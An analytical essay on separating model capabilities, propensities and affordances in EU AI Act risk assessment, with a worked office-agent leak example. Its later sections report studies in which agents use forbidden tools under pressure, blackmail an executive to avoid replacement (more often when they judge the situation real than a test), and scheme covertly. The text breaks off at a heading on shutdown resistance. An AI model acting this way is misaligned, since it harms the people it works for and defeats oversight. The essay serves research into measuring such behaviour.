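# Whether model capabilities, propensities and affordances can be cleanly separated in risk analysis

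## What the three categories are

People who analyse the risks of general-purpose AI models commonly sort the sources of risk into capabilities, propensities and affordances. A capability is something a model can do when someone directs and equips it to do so. A propensity is how likely the model is to behave in a certain way in a given range of situations. An affordance is a resource or opportunity to act that the model has, such as a tool, network access or computing power. The European Union's code of practice for these models uses the same division, and the companies that follow it test and report on their models partly in those terms. It is not fully settled how far anyone can tell the three apart in practice.

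Suppose a firm connects a language model to its files and calendar and lets it do clerical work with little supervision. This office agent could send a damaging email, such as one that gives a client the contract terms of another. Its capability is how reliably it can write and send that email when someone tells it to and gives it a working mail account. If it succeeds eight times out of ten, it has the capability to that degree, regardless of what it does in ordinary work. Its propensity is the rate at which it attempts a leak when nobody has asked for one, for example about once in ten thousand ordinary office tasks. That rate means little without the range of situations it covers, because the agent would probably attempt leaks at a different rate when filing invoices than in angry exchanges with a client. The affordance is the email tool, which the firm either has or has not connected.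 Without the tool the agent can't send the email, even though the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are unchanged.

The official wording is looser than this. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025; "the Code" from here on) sets out the three categories in an appendix to its Safety and Security chapter, which deals with the gravest risks. It calls the listed items systemic risk sources, meaning factors that might give rise to a systemic risk alone or in combination. Its glossary has no entry for capability, propensity or affordance. The appendix lists fourteen capabilities without defining the term, from offensive cyber capabilities to the control of physical systems. It gives a partial definition of propensities, "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns", and lists ten, including discriminatory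 bias, "power-seeking" and collusion with other models. This is close to research usage: *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes propensities as the tendencies of models to exhibit particular behaviours. Both descriptions leave out the range of situations, which is needed to quantify a tendency.

The third list, headed "Model affordances and other systemic risk sources", includes more than affordances. The first of its thirteen entries, access to tools, computing power or physical systems, is an affordance in the same plain sense as the office agent's email tool. Later entries include the number of users, weak security around the developer's infrastructure, the balance between attackers and defenders, and the vulnerability of the social or ecological environment that the model might affect. None of these is a resource that a model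 can use to act. The appendix's introductory sentence names four kinds of source (capabilities, propensities, affordances and contextual factors), but the appendix groups the last two under one heading. The third list is therefore a mixed class, apart from the separate problem that some individual entries could belong on two lists.

### The Code and its risk process

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code of practice with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding and requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate "systemic risk". The Act defines this as risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with a significant impact on the EU market and the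 potential to spread at scale. The Code requires every signatory to examine four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. A single leaked contract is far below that scale, and the office agent is only a convenient small-scale example.

It applies to few companies. The law presumes systemic risk in a model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps. The chairs and vice-chairs explained in a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they had drafted for about 5 to 15 providers, and warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole code, including Anthropic, Google,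 Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not listed. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. The Code still matters in that case because it informs the Commission's judgement of the alternatives, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*. The Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over these providers since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month, some of which concerned safety, security and independent evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

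A provider that follows the Code goes through four steps before it puts a model on the market. It identifies the systemic risks the model could pose, using the three lists as a prompt for possible sources. It analyses each risk by gathering background information, testing the model, tracing how harm could occur, and estimating the probability and severity of that harm. It decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step. The tests in the second step are supposed to cover the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and the provider has to update its report to the AI Office when a material change in any of the first three undermines the case for accepting the risks. Samwald and colleagues' examples of such a change are further training, access to additional tools and more computing power at the time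 of use.

The categories are no longer equal at the third step, where the provider must set tiers (levels of risk with a measurable boundary) for each of the four named risks. The provider must include capabilities in the definition of a tier and may add propensities, but affordances are not mentioned by name. This emphasis is in line with the field, which has mostly measured capabilities, according to Romero-Alvarado and colleagues. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study published by the Commission's research centre, proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks, arguing that evaluation has to extend beyond capability.

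### Apollo Research's causal chain

The ideas behind the three categories are older than the Code. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act links systemic risk to a model's capabilities, reach, autonomy and access to tools. Before that, in 2023, Shevlane and colleagues separated tests of whether a model has a dangerous capability from tests of whether the model is inclined to use it. In November of that year, the London organisation Apollo Research published a scheme with all three categories, and much of the later vocabulary is easiest to understand by starting with that scheme.

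*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, works backwards from harm to show auditors where to look. An AI system's effects come from its behaviour, which comes from its capabilities, its propensities and the affordances available to it. Capabilities and propensities come from the system's internal structure, which it acquires through learning, and learning depends on data and computing power. Decisions about security, deployment, training design and governance come earlier in the chain. In the office example, the client's loss comes from an email, which required a mail tool (an affordance), the skill to write and address it (a capability), and a tendency to do so on that occasion (a propensity). If any of the three had been missing, the client would not have lost anything in this way.

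They also define affordances broadly, as the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" that a system has. These include how many people the system interacts with, its plugins and interfaces, whether it learns from live interaction during training, and the guardrails around it. A guardrail might be a filter on the system's inputs, or a rule that it must ask a human before it spends money or runs code. One of their main recommendations is to audit any proposal to widen a system's affordances, much as the Code requires reassessment when a model gets new tools.

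Whether an agent without an email tool is capable of sending email depends on what "capable" means, and Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three senses. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do under any hypothetical set of affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities include the contextual ones, plus whatever the system could do with affordances it could obtain for itself from its present position. A chatbot in cold storage has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, but it lacks the contextual capability until someone loads it. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided, but if it could browse the web to a calculator, adding them was a reachable capability. The office agent without a mail tool has the absolute capability to send the damaging email but not the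 contextual one. Whether it has the reachable capability depends on details such as whether it can run code, has a network connection and can find a mail password among the firm's files.

On this basis Sharkey and colleagues call absolute capabilities and available affordances orthogonal. Connecting the mail tool expands what the agent can do now but does not change its absolute capabilities. This is largely a result of the definition, not an empirical finding about models. Absolute capabilities already include what the model could do with any hypothetical affordance, so providing one cannot add to them. The definition is also very broad, since it counts six-digit addition as a capability of any model that could use a calculator.

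They add that, in practice, capabilities and affordances may rise together at high levels of capability, even though the two are separate by definition. Very capable systems are worth stealing and are better able to copy themselves out of their developer's control, and either event would give them affordances that nobody intended. A sufficiently capable system with access only to a terminal might also persuade the researchers using it to connect it to the internet.

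### Elicitation and scaffolding

Testers can't determine a model's capabilities by inspecting it, at least with present methods, so they use elicitation, which is work to draw out the full range of what the model can do or tends to do. The techniques in the Code include changing the computing time the model gets per answer, giving it tools, engineering the prompts, and fine-tuning it, which is a short round of additional training. The effort should at least match what a malicious user could manage, and the set-up should match the way customers will use the model. The glossary describes elicitation as work that enhances capabilities, propensities and affordances alike, which is a little odd because an affordance such as an email tool isn't latent in the agent, and somebody has to connect it.

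Scaffolding is the software around a model that plans steps, stores notes, calls tools and feeds the results back to the model. When the office agent is asked to prepare a client meeting, the scaffold may break the job into parts, fetch the calendar and keep a list of what remains. Sharkey and colleagues divide scaffolding between two of their categories. The programs that pass outputs from one place to another influence a system's affordances, while the prompts that tell the model how to use those outputs shape its capabilities. By this rule, the code that sends a draft to the mail server affects the agent's affordances and the instructions for using that code affect its capabilities, though a firm would normally install the two together.

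That split depends on what counts as part of the model. Sharkey and colleagues analyse the AI system, which they define as the model plus its standing instructions and any database from which it retrieves text. A model with no skill in cyber-attacks may gain some when its standing instructions contain the manual for an attack tool, and they count this as a change in absolute capability even though the model's weights are the same. The Code formally covers models, not systems, but its glossary treats versions with access to different tools as versions of the same model, and its recitals commit providers to consider the surrounding software and computing resources as far as they can foresee them. "The model's capabilities" therefore has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the version and what it is equipped with.

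### Why a provider has to tell them apart

Suppose the firm tests its agent on a thousand tasks and the agent sends no damaging emails. If the agent lacks the skill, the result will hold until the firm installs a better model. If it has the skill but a low propensity to send such emails, the result is evidence mainly about situations like those in the test. If the test version had no email tool, the result will stop applying once someone connects one.

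The firm needs different tests to find out which it is. To test capability, it gives the agent the best instructions and tools it can and sees whether the leak succeeds. One success in any setting proves the agent has the capability, but no number of failures quite proves that it doesn't, since a better prompt might have worked. Propensity is harder to test, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, because the tester needs a representative sample of the enormous range of situations the agent will meet. To test the affordance, the firm lists what the agent can access, then checks what else it could reach from there.

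The remedies also differ. A provider can address a dangerous capability by withholding the model, keeping certain knowledge out of its training data, or guarding the weights more heavily. A bad propensity calls for further training, for instance to make the model refuse certain requests. An unwise affordance is often the easiest to correct, since the firm can disconnect the mail tool or require a human to approve each message. The match between category and remedy is imperfect. The Code lists filtering training data as a way to prevent bad propensities, for instance, but filtering can also limit capabilities. Still, a provider that misreads the cause can put a great deal of work into the wrong remedy. For example, training the agent to be more discreet does not stop an employee from deliberately extracting the leak from an unmodified copy.

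All this assumes that each test measures only its own category, which may be wrong for three reasons. First, capability and propensity may mix because a test records only what a model does. An agent that is unwilling to write the leak can look unable to, and an agent that tries but lacks the skill to finish can look harmless. Second, propensity and affordance may mix because a model's tendencies can change with the prompt, the tools and the surroundings. For example, an agent with a mail tool may try to send messages it never tried to send without one. Third, affordance and capability may mix because tools, scaffolding and extra computing time change how much the agent can do, which makes it hard to say what the model could do by itself.

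## What it would mean for the categories to be separate

The claim that capabilities, propensities and affordances are separate could mean any of four things. The weakest is that they are different concepts, so whether an office agent can leak a contract is a different question from whether it tends to. A stronger claim is that a tester can measure each category without knowing the others. A third is that a developer can change one without changing the others, for instance by making the agent more discreet without making it worse at email. The fourth is that a risk analyst can treat the three as independent factors, so that learning more about the agent's propensities gives no reason to revise the estimate of its capabilities.

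Some of these claims can be true when others are false. For example, height and weight are different concepts, a doctor can measure height without a scale, and people can gain weight without growing taller. But tall people tend to be heavier, so multiplying the share of people above 1.90 metres by the share above 100 kilograms gives too low a figure for the share above both thresholds.

Later sections test the claims about measurement, change and risk estimates against experiments. The claim about concepts depends more on definitions.

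### Demands and incentives

In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) make perhaps the clearest case for a conceptual difference. They argue that capabilities and propensities are both dispositions, properties defined by what a thing would do under certain conditions. A wine glass untouched on a shelf is fragile because it would break if something hit it hard enough. Similarly, an agent can be capable of leaking a contract, or inclined to, without having leaked anything.

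They write every disposition in the same form:

p(v | π, θ)

A disposition of an AI system is the probability of a behaviour v, given a context π and the system's internal properties θ. An engineer measures the fragility of a glass by keeping the glass the same and varying the force. Similarly, a tester measures a disposition by keeping the system the same, varying the features of the context that she thinks matter, and recording how the probability changes, which gives a curve rather than a single score.

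Their two worked examples are deliberately simple. For a capability, v is a correct answer to an arithmetic problem, and the tester varies the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. She can report the whole curve or a single figure from it, such as the largest number of steps at which the system still succeeds reliably. For a propensity, v is giving advice the model is not supposed to give, and the tester varies how well the user justifies the request, how urgent or vulnerable the user seems, and whether anything suggests that someone is monitoring the conversation. They expect success to fall steadily as the arithmetic problems get harder, but a propensity may rise and then fall as an incentive grows.

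The difference between capability and propensity therefore lies in which part of the context the tester varies. Some features, such as the number of steps, are demands, which make the behaviour easier or harder to carry out. Others, such as a sympathetic justification, are incentives, which affect whether the system attempts the behaviour. Voudouris and colleagues call capabilities and propensities "conceptually independent" on this basis. For example, a tester can add digits to a sum without thereby giving the model a reason to refuse it, or tell the model that nobody is watching without changing the length of the sum.

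This independence is fairly modest. Both cases use the same formula and the same θ, so training that changes θ could change both curves. The argument also depends on sorting the features of the context into demands and incentives, and Voudouris and colleagues concede that no mature theory yet identifies which features matter for AI systems.

A single change to a prompt can also affect both the agent's incentive to act and the difficulty of the task. Suppose a client tells the office agent that she must have a rival's contract terms within five minutes. The urgency gives the agent an incentive to leak them, but if it has less time to search the files, the job is also harder. Suppose that without the deadline the agent attempts the leak in 1% of such exchanges and completes 60% of its attempts, so that 6 exchanges in 1,000 end in a leak. With the deadline, the figure falls to 3 in 1,000. Counting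 leaks alone would not show whether the agent had become less willing, attempting the leak half as often and completing the same share, or more willing but less successful, attempting it in 2% of exchanges and completing 15% of its attempts.

The firm can partly resolve this with two more tests. In one it mentions the deadline but gives the agent the usual time, and in the other it cuts the time without mentioning a deadline. This works because the firm can change the time allowed and the mention of a deadline independently. It is harder with a sentence like "the contract is in the folder that the legal team has cleared for sharing", from which the agent learns both where to look and that sharing is fine. The firm could split the sentence in two, but then it would be testing different wording, and models are often sensitive to wording.

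This example doesn't refute the conceptual claim, because it still makes sense to ask how much of the change came from difficulty and how much from willingness. The two can be distinct even if every practical test changes both at once and no one can measure their separate effects.

### What "trying" means for a model

The discussion so far has relied heavily on the idea of an attempt. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, base their whole account on it. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They borrow the idea from a long philosophical debate about human abilities, where someone can speak French if she would speak it if she chose to.

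Language models may not choose anything, so Harding and Sharadin count a model as trying to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. The model has the capability if, under some background conditions (prompts, settings and so on), outputs that meet this condition reliably succeed. They say their account doesn't depend on whether this should be called "trying", and they don't assume that the model has intentions.

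They also propose a behavioural test. If someone asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57, the tester first changes 23 to 24, which should change the answer if the model is adding. Then she asks for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead, and the answer should still be 57. A model told to answer 57 to everything would fail the first check. A model told to give a random number between 50 and 60 would probably fail the second, even if it happened to answer 57 the first time. The test doesn't require correct answers, so a model can count as trying to add even if it gets the sum wrong.

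That last feature is useful for analyzing the office agent. If the agent sends a contract to the wrong client, the firm would want to know whether it was trying to leak the contract or just got the address wrong. The firm could repeat the task with a contract that is already public, which should change the agent's behavior only if it was trying to leak. The firm could then use the same confidential contract in a different file format, which should make no difference in either case.

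Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test has limits. In some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input changes the task, so there are almost no irrelevant changes to make. The test also can't distinguish between two activities that produce the same outputs in every condition. Because outputs alone can't fully determine which explanation is best, Harding and Sharadin suggest that researchers may also have to look at the model's internal computation.

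Where the test does work, it splits a behaviour into two parts. For anything that requires an attempt,

p(v | π, θ) = p(attempt | π, θ) × p(v | attempt, π, θ)

The first part is the propensity to try, and the second is close to what people mean by capability. Harding and Sharadin use the split to sort common techniques. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt mostly makes the model attempt the intended task rather than another. Asking it to reason step by step mostly raises its chance of success once it is attempting the task. Training on human feedback, which developers use to make models refuse harmful requests, mostly lowers the rate of attempts and leaves the ability alone. To support this last point, Harding and Sharadin observe that such training changes the model relatively little, that a short round of further training undoes it, and that suitable prompts get around it.

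The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability and would hold however closely attempts and success were related, so it is not evidence that the two parts are independent. The same context and system appear in both parts.

The split also leaves the tester dependent on the model's willingness to attempt the task. In Harding and Sharadin's procedure, the tester discards every output that is not an attempt and calculates the success rate from the rest. If the agent refuses 990 of 1,000 requests to leak, attempts ten and completes nine, its success rate is 90%. But that rate is based on only ten cases, which may have been the easiest because the leak looked most like ordinary work. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions about ability when a model attempts only a narrow range of the questions.

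Harding and Sharadin's hardest case is a model with perfect safety training, which never attempts hate speech, whatever the prompt. It might still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried. But most people would say the training had removed the ability, just as they might hesitate to say that someone can do something she is unable to try. To fix this, Harding and Sharadin suggest a requirement from the philosophical literature, that some suitable action be "practically available" to the model. For a language model, they measure availability by the action's probability. But that probability looks very much like a propensity, and it would now be part of the definition of a capability.

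They treat the case as hypothetical and offer the fix only in case someone needs it, so the case doesn't undermine the distinction for present models, whose refusals people can usually get around. But it does show that if a model would never do something under any conditions that anyone could arrange, no observation could distinguish "it can't" from "it never will".

### Affordances and the model's abilities

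Affordances do not fit easily into a scheme of demands and incentives. Voudouris and colleagues accept that there may be other sensible divisions of the context, and they name tool availability as a further dimension, along with the time for deliberation and the ambiguity of the prompt. On that view, the office agent's mail tool belongs to π. Later in the paper, however, they treat a model with tools as a different subject of measurement from the model alone, with different capabilities, which makes the mail tool part of the system rather than the context.

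Both choices are defensible. Harding and Sharadin treat a language model as only the mathematical function that scores possible next words or word fragments, and they count prompts, filters, tools and sampling settings as background conditions. They consider this largely a matter of convention, with the rule of thumb that a feature belongs to the model if it stays the same in every evaluation. They would also count a model with very complex scaffolding as a new model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) similarly lists tools and computing budget under a system's "operational context", apart from its architecture and version. The firm can use either convention for its agent but needs to use it consistently, or connecting the mail tool will count as a new capability in one report and only as a new affordance in the next.

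The word "affordance" adds another difficulty. The psychologist James Gibson coined it for what an environment offers an animal, such as ground to walk on or a gap to hide in. He thought affordances were real, physical facts about the environment, but relative to a particular animal, since the same gap can shelter a mouse but not a horse. The philosopher Anthony Chemero later defined an affordance as a relation between an animal's abilities and features of its surroundings. *Affordances as Properties of the Animal-Environment System* (2003) also treats affordances as belonging to the animal and its environment together, in reply to the view that they are dispositions of the environment. Researchers in this tradition have not settled on a definition.

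If affordances are relations of this kind, nobody can fully specify a model's affordances without knowing its abilities. For example, a mail tool that accepts only correctly formatted commands lets a model send email only if the model can write those commands.

This seems to contradict Sharkey and colleagues, who call absolute capabilities and available affordances orthogonal. Much of the disagreement comes from their definition of affordances, which includes both "resources" and "opportunities". The firm can list resources, such as a mail server, a network connection or ten hours of computing time, without testing the model. Opportunities exist only for an agent that can take them. So affordances are conceptually separate from capabilities if they are resources, but not if they are opportunities. The Code's entry on access to tools is about resources, but a resource adds to risk mainly through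 what a particular model can do with it.

An affordance can also block an ability without removing it. Harding and Sharadin imagine a content filter that catches every harmful output before the user sees it. The model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs, but the model and filter together lack that ability in that deployment. Harding and Sharadin call the general ability "masked" and compare it to someone's ability to break a vase that is securely wrapped in padding. In an unfiltered copy of the model, the ability would no longer be masked, so testing only the filtered product reveals little about what would happen if somebody stole the weights.

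### One function behind all three

All three categories can be defined from a single function, the probability of a behaviour in each context. Here the behaviour, v, is a completed leak by the office agent. The context consists of the situation, meaning the kind of work that comes up, and the set-up, meaning the agent's instructions, tools and computing time. The table gives invented probabilities of a leak per task.

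| Set-up | Routine work | Angry exchange with a client |
|---|---|---|
| No mail tool | 0 | 0 |
| Mail tool, ordinary instructions | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Mail tool, instructions to leak | 8 in 10 | 8 in 10 |

The agent's capability is the highest value it reaches in any permitted set-up, which is 8 in 10. Its propensity is the average across the row for normal use, weighted by how often each situation comes up. If 93% of the work is routine and 7% is angry exchanges, the average is about 8 leaks per 100,000 tasks. Its affordances determine which rows exist. If nobody connects a mail tool, only the top row remains and the highest value is zero.

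The distinction that Sharkey and colleagues draw between absolute and contextual capabilities fits this picture. Absolute capabilities are the highest value of the function over every row that anyone could add to the table, and contextual capabilities are the highest value of the same function over the rows open to the agent now.

The two summaries also respond differently to a change in the mix of tasks. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that a reported capability should not change when a tester adds more easy questions. Adding small mazes to a test raises a system's percentage score, but it doesn't change the size of maze the system can reliably solve. A propensity averaged over expected situations, however, has to change with the mix. If angry exchanges rise to 21% of the agent's work, the average rises to about 22 leaks per 100,000 tasks, even though no cell in the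 table changes.

For this reason Voudouris and colleagues would probably prefer the whole row to its average. They compare an average test score to dipping eight improvised thermometers into a cup of tea, including marked tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. Five of the eight react, so someone reports that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. The number rises with hotter tea, but it also depends heavily on which objects were used. An average propensity has the same problem unless its weights come from the situations in which people will actually use the agent. The firm may know those weights for its own office, but a provider with millions of users is unlikely to know them before release.

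Defining the categories this way makes them precise, but it also makes the numbers depend on each other. A new tool adds rows to the table, so it can raise the highest value but never lower it. The average in normal use can't be greater than the highest value, so an agent with no capability for leaks also has no propensity for completed leaks. The firm can weaken this last dependence by counting attempts instead of completed leaks, but then it has to recognise attempts, which brings back the difficulties with trying.

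Someone also has to decide which set-ups to permit. If the prompt contains the finished email and the exact command for sending it, the agent may succeed every time by copying. Harding and Sharadin would exclude that set-up, because the output is better explained as copying than as composing a leak. Fine-tuning is a less clear case. They regard a fine-tuned model as a new model, so its successes would belong in a different table. But they add that if very little extra training produces the behaviour, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. The Code treats fine-tuning as a form of elicitation, so in effect it permits it.

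### Small probabilities and many attempts

Even the highest value in the table is only a probability, and it is not obvious how high it must be to count as a capability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the probability that a model solves them within a limited computing budget. It sets one threshold for reliable solving, which excludes "lucky guesses", and another close to zero, below which success is practically impossible. Tasks in between are at the frontier of what the model is learning. Harding and Sharadin also require reliability. They imagine a program that ignores its input and strings together random text. It has some chance of producing any given email, but hardly anyone would say it can write email.

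Repetition makes the tasks in between important. If a behaviour has a probability of 0.02 on each attempt, the chance that it happens at least once in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 0.87. It takes only 35 attempts to make it more likely than not. Whether the model "can" do the thing therefore depends on how many attempts it gets, and that depends on affordances such as computing time, or on other items on the Code's third list such as the number of users. Doubling the attempts to 200 raises the chance only to about 0.98, so the risk is not proportional to the number of attempts.

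An agent that rarely succeeds is little use for work unless somebody can identify its successes. Suppose the agent writes contract clauses, and 2% of its drafts would hold up in court. If it writes a hundred drafts, there is an 87% chance that at least one is good, and a manager with a perfect way to check them would find it. A manager who can't tell good drafts from bad ones has to pick at random, so her chance of getting a good one is still 2%. With a check that passes every good draft but also 5% of the bad ones, about two good drafts and five bad ones would pass on average, so a draft that passes has roughly a 29% chance of being good. The agent is the same in each case, but its usefulness depends on how well the manager can check its drafts.

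A leaked email harms the client whether or not anyone at the firm notices. If the probability of a leak is 0.02 per task, there is an 87% chance of at least one leak over 100 independent tasks. Harding and Sharadin mention in a note that for some harmful capabilities, a single situation in which the model does the harmful thing may be enough for concern, so the threshold for reliability should depend on the capability. This applies only to events that do damage by themselves. One workable weapon design among 99 useless ones does no harm until somebody identifies and builds it, so a malicious user without a good way to test designs is in the same position as the manager with her drafts.

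The figure of 0.87 also assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to end in a leak, which may well be wrong for language models. Suppose the average is 0.02 because the agent always leaks in 2% of situations and never in the rest. If the firm draws 100 situations at random, the chance of at least one leak is still 0.87. But if it picks one situation at random and repeats it 100 times, the chance is 0.02, because the agent leaks either every time or never. A tester who repeats a single prompt can therefore see no leaks in 100 attempts from an agent that will almost certainly leak during a few months of varied office work.

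## How prompts and context change measured propensities

To measure how often an office agent leaks contracts, a tester writes a scenario, such as an inbox in which a client presses for a rival's terms. She writes the agent's instructions, chooses its tools and runs the scenario many times. A person or another model then reads each run and decides whether the agent leaked anything. The measured propensity is the share of runs with a leak.

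Each of these choices can change that share. The scenario can give the agent a motive, for instance through an email saying that the firm will replace it tomorrow. The instructions can set a goal or forbid leaks. The tools determine what else the agent can do, and an agent that cannot ask a manager may have to choose between leaking and failing at the task. The judge may count attempts or only completed leaks. A long run also gives the agent more chances to leak than a single reply.

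A limited number of runs can miss rare behaviour. If the agent leaks nothing in 100 independent runs, its true rate of leaking in that scenario could still be about 3%. Testers who study rare behaviour therefore tend to adjust the scenario until the behaviour appears. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues had to do this at the UK's AI Security Institute for *Propensity Inference* (2026), because the first versions of their tests typically produced no cases of the behaviour they wanted to study. The measured rate then applies to a scenario that the tester kept because it produced the behaviour.

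### Pressure and tool names

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested what twelve models do when the permitted way to finish a task keeps failing. Each of its 979 scenarios gives an agent a job in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security or "self-proliferation" (an AI system copying itself and gathering resources). The agent has two main tools, and either is supposed to finish the job. One is safe, while the instructions forbid the other and describe the harm it would do. Both are simulated, so the agent can use a chemical tool without knowing any chemistry. The safe tool always returns an error, with a note that the agent did nothing wrong.

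The agent then receives up to twelve messages of rising intensity, the first from automated systems and the last from executives. Sehwag and colleagues ran every scenario with six kinds of pressure: deadlines, financial losses, scarce computing resources, offers of more influence, threats to the agent itself, and weaker monitoring. This produced 5,874 tasks, and the score is the percentage in which the agent uses the forbidden tool at any point. The researchers also repeated the pressured runs with a harmless-sounding name for the forbidden tool. In one case, a name that mentioned forced "privilege escalation" became one about direct access to logs. The tool's function and the warnings about it stayed the same.

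| Model | No pressure, harmful name | Full pressure, harmful name | Full pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Only the tool names differ between the last two columns. A new name doesn't make a tool any easier to use, so the change is in what the agent is inclined to do. The names also affect how the models rank, since o4-mini misuses tools about half as often as o3-mini when the names are harmful, but more often when they are harmless. Few companies would name a real tool after the damage it does, so the last column may be closer to ordinary use than the middle one.

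The effect of pressure is less clear, because adding pressure also gives the agent more chances to misuse the tool. An agent that holds out gets thirteen opportunities (one before any pressure and one after each message), and a single misuse counts against it. GPT-4o misused the tool in 4.7% of tasks without pressure. If it had that same chance at each of thirteen independent opportunities, its score would be 1 − 0.953^13, or 46.5%. Sehwag and colleagues measured almost exactly this score under full pressure, so repetition alone could in principle explain the whole increase.

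Repetition can't explain everything, though. The same calculation for Gemini 2.0 Flash gives 39%, but its measured score was 78%. More than 90% of GPT-4o's misuse came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages had some effect. But a neutral reminder to finish the job might have had the same effect. Runs with twelve neutral reminders would help to separate the effect of pressure from the effect of being reminded.

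Incentives don't all push models in the same direction either. The benchmark *GAIN* (2026) compares how people and models decide whether to follow an imperfect rule, break it, or refer the decision to someone else. The prospect of personal gain raised the rate at which people broke the rule from 10.9% to 20.1%. Models broke it less often when they stood to gain, with rates between 0.6% and 4.0% for GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss. GPT-5 referred the decision to someone else in 31% of cases without pressure and in 54% to 72% of cases with it. The agents that Sehwag and colleagues tested couldn't refer the decision to anyone, and if they declined to continue, they just received the next message.

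### Goals, threats and whether the model thinks the test is real

Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" measured models' propensity to harm the organisation they work for to protect themselves or reach a goal. According to VentureBeat, the researchers placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, where the models could read email and act without approval. They varied whether the company planned to replace the model and whether the company's direction conflicted with the model's goal. In the main scenario, the model could blackmail the executive responsible for replacing it. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

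*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) includes in its headline the condition that the models' goals or existence were under threat. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the researchers also deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals, and that models preferred ethical ways when they had them. Anthropic also cautioned that the prompts placed many important facts side by side, which may have inclined the models to use all of them. When the models were explicitly instructed not to engage in such behaviour, the blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. At the time, Anthropic knew of no case in real use.

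The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. This difference may well be strong evidence that the model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it, but the researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote and didn't assign them at random. If the model happened to reason more carefully about the emails in some runs, it might have been more likely in those runs both to notice that the story was contrived and to reject blackmail, even if neither conclusion caused the other.

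A tester can avoid this problem by putting the statement in the prompt herself. *The Shadow Self* (2026) includes such instructions, one of which says that the agent's actions have no real-life consequences. But a model may not believe the statement, so varying the prompt isn't quite the same as varying whether the model thinks the situation is real.

The rates also go out of date quickly. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a rerun of the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario from Anthropic's study. The rerun produced no harmful actions in any of 16 combinations of model, scenario and prompting method, although some of the blackmail runs ended while the model was still deliberating and seemed to be heading towards refusal. The models may have become safer, or they may have recognised a famous scenario, and *Narration-of-Thought* calls for harder and less public ones.

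*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tests which features of such scenarios matter most. It uses 400 scenarios in which an agent has an ordinary task that it can finish honestly, and varies whether they include a long-term goal (such as staying in use), pressure, hints about how to pursue the goal, and monitoring. The paper measures "scheming", the covert pursuit of a goal at odds with the assigned task, in five older models. With none of these four features, the scheming rate was between 22% and 32%. Pressure alone added 2 to 8.5 percentage points. When the prompt stated a long-term goal, the rate was between 74% and 81% in the four models for which the paper gives figures, and adding pressure to the goal made little difference.

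The contrast between goals and pressure is large enough that it probably reflects a real property of these models. The baseline of 22% to 32% is much less reliable, partly because Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model schemed in it when given a goal and a hint. Some of the baseline may also consist of false alarms from their automated judge. On a sample of runs that people had labelled too, the judge had 83% accuracy, 83% precision (the share of runs it labelled as scheming that people labelled the same way) and perfect recall (it missed no scheming). These figures are compatible only if it labelled every run in the sample as scheming, including the 17% that people had labelled as not scheming. The check therefore gives no evidence that the judge can identify runs without scheming.

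### Models that resisted shutdown

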